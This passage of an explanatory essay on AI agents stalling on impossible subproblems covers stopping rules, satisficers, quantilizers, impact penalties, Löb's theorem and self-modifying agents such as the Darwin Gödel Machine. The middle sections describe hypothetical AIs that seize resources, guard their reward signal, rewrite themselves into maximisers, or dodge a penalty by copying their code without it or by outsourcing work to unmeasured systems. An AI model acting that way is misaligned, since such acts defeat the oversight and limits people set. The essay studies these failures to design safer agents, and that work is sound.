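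Hay and colleagues also tried a stopping rule of this kind in the board game Go. They modified Pachi, one of the leading Go programs at the time, to stop simulating when another simulation was worth too little and save the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against a version that used a standard search method. The two versions also differed in how they chose what to simulate, so the result can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone. Still, it supports the claim that a program can do better overall by ending its search on one decision early and using the time saved on later ones.

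### Partial answers and better programs

A stopping rule is more useful if the agent has a usable answer when it stops. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 for a method that always has an answer available and improves it over time. A program that plans a truck's deliveries could begin with any route that reaches every village, then shorten it until the truck has to leave. A chess program can look one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move found when its time runs out. Some methods can stop at any moment, while others must be given the deadline before they start. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys how to control systems built from several such methods when finding the optimal answer is infeasible or not worth the computation.

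Anytime algorithms fit some subproblems much better than others. Half an hour of planning gives the truck a usable route, but an unfinished proof is usually worth nothing. The subproblems in the trap argument tend to be all-or-nothing, which is part of why they look dangerous. An agent can sometimes get around this by splitting the task into steps that are each useful on their own. The malaria machine could first prove that its successor will not exceed its memory, then that it will not alter its goal, and so on. If it had to stop after the second proof, it would still have those two results.

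Russell and Subramanian approach the problem through the design of the whole program. One of the standards of rationality they compare is calculative rationality, which an agent meets if it eventually arrives at what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. They point out that this standard has little practical value, since a chess program can meet it and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to choose a move. An agent stuck in an intelligence trap doesn't meet even this standard, because it never arrives at a choice.

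They propose bounded optimality instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that performs best in its environment out of all the programs its hardware can run. In the worked example, the agent could run "search until you find a solution" or "search for seven hours, then go back to the next-best plan". The first has a 70% chance of losing 2 units an hour forever, while the second has an expected profit of about 11.5. The second performs better on the same hardware, so the first cannot be bounded-optimal.

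This standard applies to the program, so the agent itself need not calculate the best stopping time before every decision. That calculation can be harder than the original problem, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald considered the optimal version intractable. In practice, agents use approximations such as the one-step rule. Choosing when to stop still uses some of the agent's limited computing resources, and *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) treats this as a problem of dividing those resources between making that choice and solving the original problem.

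Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate them with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. Nobody has done the same for anything like a superintelligence. Bounded optimality is a standard for judging designs, and engineers can build a machine that fails to meet it. It does show that a machine that stalls on one subproblem has wasted abilities that a different program could have used.

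### What the agent does after it stops

Giving up on a subproblem is only useful if the agent has something else to do. The simplest option is to act without solving it, as the malaria machine does when it compares the expected utility of switching on its successor with that of carrying on alone.

The agent could also work on an easier problem that serves nearly the same purpose. A consistent formal system that cannot prove its own consistency can still prove that no derivation shorter than a million steps leads to a contradiction, since there are finitely many such derivations and a program could in principle check them all. If that check would take too long, the agent could lower the number of steps. The statistician Bruno de Finetti similarly proposed considering only possibilities that a finite procedure can verify. An agent that followed this proposal would not have to decide whether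 it lives in a simulation that no observation could reveal.

Often the agent can also avoid the question. In a small informal experiment, Simon gave students and friends a business problem that could end in a very large profit or in ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. They were very reluctant to choose from the options he allowed, and instead tried to invent new ones that depended less on the event. The malaria machine might likewise leave its own code alone and buy more laboratory equipment, which would speed up its work without raising the question of whether a successor is sound. This works only if some route to the goal avoids the impossible step, and Christiano and Dai disagreed about whether one does.

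The agent can also return to a problem after giving up. In the worked example, suppose it gives up after seven hours and then gets a faster computer that halves the cost of an hour's work to 1. The expected gain of 1.65 now exceeds the cost, so the agent resumes work. If it still hasn't succeeded, it gives up again after the tenth hour.

### Missing estimates and goals that allow no trade-offs

All of these calculations require the agent to have the right numbers. Someone repairing a car can estimate the chance of finding a fault in the next hour from past repairs. An AI system trying to prove its own reasoning sound has no record of similar problems, so it is much less clear where it would get a 30% probability of success. Simon made this objection himself in 1955, when his main argument was that real agents generally do not know the cost of finding new options and have no fixed weights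 for comparing one aim with another. Even in Go, where a program can play thousands of practice games, Hay and colleagues had to experiment to find a good value for the cost of a simulation.

An overconfident agent wastes more hours, but each failure lowers its estimate until it stops. If the agent in the worked example had started with a 90% probability of solvability instead of 30%, it would have stopped after 20 failures instead of seven. At 99%, it would have stopped after 31. An agent with no probability estimates can still end its search with Simon's method, by lowering its standard after each failure. However, Russell and Subramanian criticise work on satisficing for not producing a general account of how to design satisficing agents, and an agent that settles for "good enough" can have safety problems of its own.

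Ill-defined problems are harder to fit into the model because a question such as "will the successor be myself?" may have no correct answer to which the agent can assign a probability. The agent can still estimate the value of choosing a definition and moving on, but only if it recognises that the problem requires this.

A more serious difficulty arises when the agent's goals allow no trade-offs. The usual theory assumes that a large enough gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another. This assumption fails for an agent with lexicographic preferences. Such an agent compares options by its most important goal and considers the second goal only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same.

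Whether such an agent stalls depends on its top priority. If the malaria machine's top priority is never to create an unsound successor, it can satisfy that fully by creating no successors, and then fight malaria as its second priority. But if its top priority is to find out whether its own reasoning is sound, every hour of work on that question has some tiny chance of success, and no number of malaria deaths can outweigh that chance. The chance shrinks with each failure but never reaches zero, so the machine keeps searching.

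Such an agent could stop if it had a separate standard for each goal. Engineers already do something like this when they maximise a machine-learning classifier's accuracy within limits on its false-alarm rate and running time. In a theory by the economist Reinhard Selten, an agent with several goals it cannot compare has an aspiration level for each, which it raises or lowers according to what is achievable. A machine of this kind could lower its standard for self-knowledge without deciding how many lives a proof is worth.

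## The case that seeking certainty leads to taking resources, not to stalling

A machine that ranked self-knowledge above everything else would search for ever, and it could add to the computers it started with. More hardware, more electricity and better protection against being switched off would all raise its chance of finding an answer. Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligence seeking certainty could acquire these things. He calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal and leaves no room for what people value. Such an agent would be stuck on a question, like the agent in the trap argument, but it would still be harmful.

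### Counting paperclips

Bostrom imagines an AI system whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. We would like it to build a factory, make the clips and stop. But it can check that a million good clips exist only through its sensors and memory, which might be faulty. A sensible agent never assigns a probability of exactly zero to having failed, so it has a reason to keep making clips in case it miscounted.

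Changing the goal to exactly one million removes the reason to make extra clips, but the system can still keep recounting and inspecting the clips, and build more and more computers to look for some obscure mistake. A goal of between 999,000 and 1,001,000 clips fails in the same way. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives a version with only ten clips. The malaria machine would have this problem too, because after curing the last known patient it could never be sure that no untested person still carried the parasite.

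Some invented figures show when the checking ends. Suppose the system's utility is 1 if the clips exist and 0 if they don't. It starts with a 1% doubt that they exist, and each round of checking and repair cuts the doubt to a tenth of what it was. The gain from a round is how much the doubt falls. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.000001 per round.

| Round | Doubt afterwards | Gain | Gain minus cost |
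|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.008999 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.000899 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.00009 | 0.000089 |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |
| 5 | 0.00001% | 0.0000009 | −0.0000001 |

Without a cost, every round has a positive gain, so the system never has a reason to stop, even though the rounds cannot add more than 0.01 in total. With the cost, it stops after four rounds and accepts a one-in-a-million doubt. Changing the cost has a limited effect, as with the agent that gave up after seven hours. A cost a thousand times smaller adds only three rounds. But if the cost fell tenfold with each round, as the gain does, the gain would always be 9,000 times the cost and the checking would never end.

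Bostrom expects roughly this pattern for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it can build self-reproducing space probes, it only needs to supply the resources for one launch, and the probes collect matter and energy from then on. Expanding indefinitely could then be worthwhile even if returns diminish steeply. Caring less about the distant future would not change this, because the agent would discount the resources needed for another probe in the future as heavily as the future benefit. He thinks agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may often find expansion not worthwhile.

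The system's goal also affects what it gives up by checking. Unlike the malaria machine, a system whose only goal is a million clips, and which almost certainly has them, has no other use for its time. Checking may use a great deal of electricity, but the system gives up nothing it values.

The calculation assumes that the system can always find an action that lowers its doubt. Suppose it might be hallucinating so thoroughly that every check would give the same result whether or not the clips existed. Checking would then not change the probability that they exist, so the gain would be zero. Some checks could also do harm, for instance by bending a clip. Bostrom cautiously writes that the system would "quite possibly always" expect more utility from continuing than from halting.

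### Stuck but active

Bostrom accepts premise 2 of the trap argument, that the agent cannot complete the subproblem with certainty. His system also behaves much as premise 3 describes, except that it does not stop without certainty, whereas the agent in the trap argument does not start without it. Unlike the malaria machine, his system can get stuck without a special rule or an infinitely bad outcome. It keeps checking because it compares expected utilities, so its designers could cause the problem simply by leaving out a penalty for further checking.

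A superintelligence absorbed in an impossible question could still harm people. In Bostrom's second example, which he credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI system has the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The system turns the Solar System into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and uses the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. The answer itself would be harmless. If the hypothesis were true but unprovable from the system's axioms, the search for a proof would never end, and the system would be in an intelligence trap while still taking resources.

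A stuck agent is likely to take resources if it expects them to help. They usually help with empirical doubts and long computations. But if infinite utilities make all the agent's options tie, building a bigger computer scores no better than doing nothing. An agent with an ill-defined question might still build the computer if it believed the question had a hidden answer. Anyone trying to stall an unsafe system with hard philosophical problems would have to choose them very carefully, because the wrong one could give the system a reason to take more resources.

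Bostrom also doubts that a system in control of its own reward would become idle the way the sliding-block puzzle program does. If its goal is high reward for as long as possible, it has a reason to guard the reward signal and build backups. He allows that some designs, perhaps including the puzzle program, might shut down safely instead.

### Stopping at a threshold

An obvious fix is to let the agent stop before it is certain. AI safety researchers call this aim "mild optimisation", meaning that the agent does a task well enough and then stops trying to do it better. The term describes a design goal and doesn't specify what would make the agent stop searching.

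The simplest proposal is a probability threshold. People already use similar rules. For example, the World Health Organization certifies a country as malaria-free after three consecutive years without local transmission, even though a parasite might have survived somewhere. If the paperclip system had to be 99.99% sure, it would stop after two rounds of checking.

Bostrom considers a system that looks for a plan with at least a 95% chance of success and adopts the first one it finds. He objects that this rule sets a minimum chance of success but doesn't limit what the plan does. If the first plan the system finds is to make success as probable as possible by every available means, that plan meets the threshold. The system then stops searching and starts carrying out a plan that involves endless checking.

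Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, gives another reason for doubt in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. With a target of 9 paperclips, for example, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Suppose that it can rewrite its own code. If *A* is the agent and *U* its utility, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid A \text{ maximises } U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid A \text{ satisfices } U]$$

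A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes one with lower expected utility. A satisficer could therefore reach any target within its reach by turning itself into a maximiser. If its original plan is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, rewriting itself is the quicker way to reach the target.

A commenter under the post described a case where a satisficer must rewrite itself as a maximiser to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to play a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 clips, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximiser before the game starts, she will refuse the 9, so she expects (8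 + 10)/2 = 9 and meets her target. A satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance would not need the rewrite, but it would have to refuse the 9 clips as a maximiser would.

Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. This is a fair objection to the post's title, because outside cases like Sally's, the rule permits the agent to become a maximiser but gives it no reason to prefer that. The rule also permits extreme gambles. A one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> clips has an expected value of 10, so it meets a target of 9, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. A safe satisficer would need a further rule for choosing among the options that meet the target, and its safety would depend mostly on that rule.

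One suggestion in the same discussion was to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the target again. One reply was that the agent might then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, to avoid ever receiving bad news. The agent would stop checking, but it also wouldn't notice if someone stole the clips.

### Choosing at random from good actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise alternative called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

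This makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original distribution, which limits the expected harm. If every action has some cost of zero or more, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[\text{cost}]$$

Suppose a human factory manager has a one in a billion chance of seizing a power station to run more checks on some paperclips. The chance is at most one in 100 million for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most one in 10 million for a 0.01-quantilizer. When *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the manager. The designers don't have to know in advance which actions are harmful. *When to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that, for a given limit on how much likelier any action may become, no other method achieves a higher expected utility.

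Quantilizers also partly avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a target, but a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely would.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which could bring the checking back in the paperclip count. Suppose a manager who has just counted the clips would recount them one time in ten, and nothing else the manager might do would lower the doubt as much. Recounting then makes up the top 10% of actions, so a 0.1-quantilizer that chose afresh after every count would recount every time. It would be certain to make nine recounts in a row, which the manager would do only one time in a billion. It could avoid this by choosing a whole plan once, at the start. The limit would then apply to the plan, and the checking would end because people rarely plan to check for ever.

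The method also depends on the original distribution. According to MIRI, quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The contributor favours risk-averse AI systems, for which each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the last. Such a system might turn down a gamble on seizing power in favour of a modest but guaranteed reward. But checking the paperclips itself reduces risk, so a risk-averse system that could check safely would have at least as much reason to do it.

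### Limits on effort and impact

The designers could also penalise computing time directly. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post from 2015, proposes an AI system that minimises the computing time it needs to find a plan with a 90% chance of success. Its example is a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips. A separate system, which only makes predictions, estimates the chance that each plan will work. The planner stops at the first plan that reaches 90%, and it has no reason to make itself more intelligent unless that would save time overall.

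But the penalty applies to the time spent finding the plan, not to the effects of carrying it out. When asked why plans that are quick to find should be safer, the post's author replied that less powerful intelligences could have thought of them. This rules out some exotic dangers, but a crude plan can also do a lot of damage. The author also notes that the system might save time by submitting a copy of its own code with the penalty removed, and suggests penalising long plans as well or keeping the system from reading its code.

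Armstrong's "reduced impact" proposal, which the post also describes, penalises an AI system for changing the world too much. The paperclip system would stop checking once the penalty for another check outweighed the benefit of reducing its remaining doubt. It could never be certain that its impact had been small, and might try to check that too, but the equipment for doing so would count as impact. Measuring impact is difficult because the measure has to include everything people care about and ignore trivial changes. The system could also avoid the penalty by handing the checking to another system whose effects the measure failed to include.

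Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggested fixed limits on energy, computing cycles and the area in which the system may act. A fixed limit ends the search even if the system is still uncertain, so it doesn't depend on the system correctly judging whether more checking is worthwhile. The limit must also cover resources that belong to others, because a system limited only in its own energy use might persuade a thousand people to count paperclips for it.

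### The objection that the goal is too literal

Critics reply that nobody would build a superintelligence with one literal goal and no penalty for anything else. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, thinks such stories project the psychology of dominant males onto machines. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom can accept that, since the system he describes takes resources only because they make it slightly more likely to achieve its goal, not to dominate anyone.

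A commenter on the notes made a better objection, that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals and would not combine them into a single measure to maximise. Checking paperclips would take time from the agent's other goals, which would probably stop the endless recount. It wouldn't stop the agent from taking resources for those other goals. Another commenter doubted that anyone would pay the electricity bill for a system that never stopped optimising, but refusing to pay would stop the system only while its owners still controlled the electricity supply.

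Bostrom's defenders also say that the paperclips are only an illustration. Bostrom told Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) that the goal "could be anything". A note on *Paperclip maximizer*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI safety, makes the same point. The worry is about any goal that differs somewhat from what people want, including goals that don't look stupid.

Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might understand perfectly well what people meant by "make a million paperclips". It would still act on the goal it has, and would consider what its designers meant only where that helped with the goal. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed the instruction to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. The commenter argued that a system that couldn't understand the second half could hardly understand the first. But designers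 who can specify a paperclip may still be unable to specify what counts as disturbing the world, because that requires getting many more things right.

The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, but admits that he doesn't know what to make of Bostrom's replies. Bostrom seems to consider the risk significant no matter how far-fetched the possibilities become, and Danaher finds it hard to say what standard of plausibility should apply to a machine so unlike anything that exists. Danaher also mentions Richard Loosemore's critique that the worry about literal goals assumes a style of AI design that developers need not follow.

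The critics are right that almost any positive, steady penalty would end the paperclip count after a few rounds. But the penalty also has to cover the harm the system does to others. Suppose the 0.000001 in the example covers only the system's own computing time. The system still stops after four rounds, but if the fourth round involves locking up everyone who might steal a paperclip, the calculation leaves out the harm to those people.

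## Does an agent need to prove itself sound?

The malaria machine refused to switch on a smarter version of itself without a proof that the new version would never make a serious mistake. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that a machine that acts only on proof cannot, by the obvious method, approve even an exact copy of itself. The difficulty is that, to rely on its successor's proofs, the machine has to assume that the successor's formal system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true.

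### Löb's theorem and the successor

Take a formal system T that can do ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". *Embedded Agency* gives Löb's theorem as

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

In words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for those P that it can prove anyway. This seems too restrictive, since the statement amounts only to trusting T's proofs and so should be provable for every P. But if T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

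The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Adding the assumption "P is false" to T gives a larger system. This system can prove that T does not prove P, because if T did, P would be true. But if T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The larger system has therefore proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So "P is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

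Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this result to self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose machine A takes an action only if T proves the action safe. A is considering building machine B, which runs faster but uses the same system T and rule.

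1. A cannot list the actions B will take, because B will find options that A has not thought of.
2. A does know B's rule, so it knows that B will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe.
3. To approve B, A has to get from "T proves that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe", for every action *b* open to B.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that step only if T already proves that *b* is safe. T would then have to prove every action open to B safe, including, say, releasing a new strain of the parasite.

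If T is sound and some of those actions are unsafe, A will never find the proof it is searching for. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the "Löbian obstacle".

A could avoid the obstacle by checking each of B's actions in advance, but then B could do only what A had already worked out, and there would be little reason to build it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", which requires a theory of trust to cover successors whose choices the first agent cannot predict. A's trust in such a successor has to be based on how the successor makes its choices.

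The Löbian obstacle blocks even ordinary changes to a program, as well as the choice to leave it unchanged. This makes it more serious than the fact that some safe changes have no proof of safety, since a cautious designer might gladly do without those changes. Tomorrow's malaria machine will act on proofs that today's machine has not checked, so today's machine cannot prove in this way that it is safe to leave itself switched on. Limited memory does not remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for programs with bounded resources.

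### When a proof makes itself true

Löb's theorem can also lead a machine to act badly rather than get stuck. *Embedded Agency* describes a program whose only goal is to get as much money as possible, and which must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It spends a long time searching for proofs of what each choice would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the five pays more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

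Let P be the statement "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". If the program found a proof of P, it would take the five and get $5. The second half of P would also be true, because the program would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So a proof of P would make P true. The program's system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P. Given enough time to search, the program always finds this proof and takes the five, so more thought does not correct the mistake.

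The same reasoning can also prevent a stall. Suppose two programs each cooperate only if they find a proof that the other will cooperate. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. With enough time to search, the programs find it and cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. So whether an agent that waits for proof gets stuck, makes a mistake or succeeds can depend on what it is trying to prove.

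### The button that nobody presses

The clearest formal case of a stall arises if the designers avoid the obstacle by letting each machine trust its successor's proofs completely.

Imagine an endless line of machines, one for each day. They all have the goal that somebody presses a certain button at least once, no matter when. Each machine first looks for a proof that somebody will press the button even if this machine doesn't. If it finds one, it does nothing, and otherwise it presses the button. The machine on the first day can reason as follows.

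1. Tomorrow's machine will follow the same rule.
2. It will therefore either press the button or find a proof that a later machine will press it.
3. Whatever tomorrow's machine proves is true.
4. So somebody will press the button after today, and today's machine can leave it alone.

The second machine and every machine after it can reason in the same way. Each proves that some machine will press the button, but none ever does. This is the formal version of the procrastination paradox that Yampolskiy describes for a system that keeps putting off an improvement.

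Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an endless series contains Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and proves the next theory sound, then all the theories have only "nonstandard models". A model is a structure in which a theory's axioms are true, and a nonstandard one contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such theories may be free of contradictions, but none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. In the example, the machines' theory implies that somebody presses the button on some day, but this is true only if the day's number is one of the extra ones, and such a day never comes.

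The machines stall, since they keep running and make no progress, but they are not in an intelligence trap, because they wrongly believe the matter is settled and so have no open question. A little doubt would help them, because a machine that gave its successor even a small chance of failing would do better to press the button itself, if pressing had no downside.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, questioned whether there was any problem to solve. In the paradox, each machine can rely on the next to press the button, and because there is no last machine, none presses it. If the universe is finite, or if the first machine builds in an order of succession that has to end, some machine will press it. With a known deadline of 100 days, for example, the hundredth machine has no successor to rely on and has to press the button.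 The other 99 were right to leave it alone, though the goal is met at the last possible moment. A machine that could not rule out that today was the last day could not prove that a successor would press the button, so it would press it at once.

This is a good reply for most practical goals. Another repair is to give the machine a goal for which actions taken late enough hardly matter. The malaria machine could have such a goal, but the repair does not suit every goal. If the goal is for civilisation to last for ever, surviving for any finite number of years may not count as nearly achieving it.

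### Ways round the obstacle

The obstacle arises when a machine and its successor use the same proof system. One solution is to give the successor a weaker one. System 0 is Peano arithmetic, and each higher system adds the assumption that everything the system below it proves is true. A machine that uses system 3 can approve a successor that uses system 2, which can approve one that uses system 1, which can approve one that uses system 0. The machine that uses system 0 cannot approve any successor.

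This limits the number of generations, and each successor can prove slightly less than its predecessor. These limits may matter little in practice. The designers could start with system 1,000,000,000, and most people who trust arithmetic would accept the extra assumptions, which are also unlikely to affect a plan to distribute mosquito nets. But the starting number is arbitrary, and a machine that reached system 0 would have to keep its existing code or stop requiring this kind of proof. An endless descending series would avoid the limit on generations, but the theorem on nonstandard models applies to it.

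Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also proposes "parametric polymorphism", which uses the same system in every generation. The system has a symbol κ (kappa) that stands for an unspecified number of steps. Roughly, a machine proves that its plan is safe for κ steps and trusts its successor's proofs for κ − 1 steps. Because the argument has the same form whatever κ is, no generation needs a weaker system than the one before. However, the machine only gets a guarantee for that unspecified number of steps, not for all time.

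The logician Dan Willard studied theories that can prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic, and Willard's have slightly too little. They can describe multiplication but cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product. These theories are exceptions to the usual summary that no system can prove itself consistent, but they would not help the malaria machine very much. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent, so a system's proof of its own consistency is weak evidence by itself. The machine also needs more than consistency. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false. A successor's system could likewise be consistent and still prove that an unsafe action is safe.

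### Trust without certainty

The most promising way around this obstacle is to use probabilities. The machine could estimate, from tests and from what it knows about B's design, that 99.99% of the actions B proves safe are safe. This estimate does not commit the machine to thinking that every possible action is probably safe, as a proof would under Löb's theorem. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically.

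A machine that does this needs probabilities for mathematical statements as well as for events in the world. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI gave a method for this in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. It keeps adjusting the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the algorithm comes to treat its own later prices as reliable and to give a high probability to the claim that its axioms lead to no contradiction within a given number of steps, even when that number grows very fast. However, these guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

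Trusting one's future beliefs differs from trusting one's future actions. Demski and colleagues prove some basic results about actions, presented as mathematical sketches. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent gives the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. If the payoff depends only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that involves self-modification, another behaves the same way without it and scores equally well.

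Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because one large calculation makes all the choices and no later version has to earn the trust of an earlier one. A more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and chooses again, knowing that this is its second try. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks it probably chose red the first time, it will choose red again, although two greens would have been better. Such an agent might want to rewrite itself.

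Demski and colleagues first rule this out by assuming that no such coordination problems arise. They then criticise their own proof for resting on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and replace that assumption with narrower ones. One is roughly that the agent expects to lose nothing by leaving a later choice to its later self. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, allows this assumption to be slightly wrong. The error carries over to the final result without growing, but the notes do not claim that this guarantees trust. So even in the probabilistic setting, these theorems assume that agents have some trust in themselves and extend that trust to self-modification.

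Some people who work on the Löbian obstacle have a good argument against relying on probabilities alone, which is that small risks add up. Suppose each rewrite a machine makes to itself has an independent one in a million chance of corrupting its goal. The goal then has about a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites and practically no chance of surviving a billion. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion, the risk per rewrite has to be about one in 100 billion. Ordinary testing could not show that a risk was so low, but a proof might rule out whole classes of error.

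This is the best reason I have found in these debates for designers to want something close to premise 3, the rule against acting without certainty. It supports high standards for rewrites, and a machine that cannot meet them can make fewer rewrites. If the malaria machine rewrote itself only a hundred times, a one-in-a-million risk each time would add up to one in 10,000. The machine would be less capable than it might have been, but it could go on fighting malaria.

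### How people check proof checkers

Mathematicians and engineers face the same problem when they ask whether a proof assistant is itself correct. They usually check as much as they can and state what they have to assume.

HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small core, is an early example. In 2006 its creator, John Harrison, used it to check a model of its own core. He could not expect to prove the full system consistent from within itself, so he proved two related results instead. The full system proves the consistency of a version without the axiom that an infinite set exists. With an extra axiom that provides a much larger infinite set, HOL Light proves the consistency of the full system. In both cases a stronger system proves a weaker one consistent, as in the descending series of proof systems.

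The MetaCoq project did something similar for Coq, the proof assistant that checked the value of the fifth Busy Beaver number. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues noted that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's core. They wrote a new checker for most of Coq's core language, in Coq, and proved it correct on the assumption that every computation in that language finishes. If Coq is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption, because the assumption implies that Coq is consistent. But the proof shows that thousands of lines of code are correct if this one assumption holds, and logicians have studied the language it describes for decades.

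For Lean, another proof assistant, Mario Carneiro wrote a checker called Lean4Lean in Lean itself. In 2024 he reported that it could check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and ran 20–50% slower than the original checker. He had only begun to prove it correct, but it was already useful because two separately written checkers are less likely to share a bug than one checker is to have a bug.

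The malaria machine could treat its own reasoning the same way. It could check its code against a short list of stated assumptions, test those assumptions where it can, and continue its work. If its rule required a proof with no assumptions, no amount of checking would meet that requirement.

### The Gödel machine and its Darwinian successor

A machine can also keep a strict proof requirement without stalling, as long as the search for a proof does not hold up its other work. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. One program works on the machine's task, another searches for proofs about the machine itself, and the two share the available time. This is a form of dovetailing, in which a machine runs several computations in turn so that none can block the rest.

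The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's initial code and its goal. It can rewrite any part of the machine, including itself, but only after proving that making the change now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. If it never finds such a proof, the machine carries on with its original program. A malaria machine built this way that gave half its time to the search would keep fighting malaria at half speed, which could be a serious waste but would not be a stall.

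The Löbian obstacle may still limit which changes a Gödel machine can make. If the benefit of a rewrite depends on the new version's future proofs being correct, the old version needs some reason to trust them. The search might therefore find only minor improvements. A more basic difficulty is that proving that a change to a complicated program will help in the real world requires axioms that describe the world accurately.

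The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests each change to itself instead of requiring a proof. It is a coding agent built around an existing language model, an AI system that generates text and code. The agent edits its own code, including its tools and the way it organises its work, but leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers run each new version on a set of programming tasks and keep working versions in an archive, from which the system picks versions to modify further. It can also pick versions with lower scores, because a change that does not help immediately may make a later improvement possible.

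After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from open-source projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains show that an agent can improve itself without proving that its changes are safe or beneficial, at least when people supply the tests and the underlying model stays the same. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber and colleagues presented later in 2025, also relies on tests. It chooses which version to develop further by estimating how well each version's descendants will do, since an agent that scores well does not always produce good successors.

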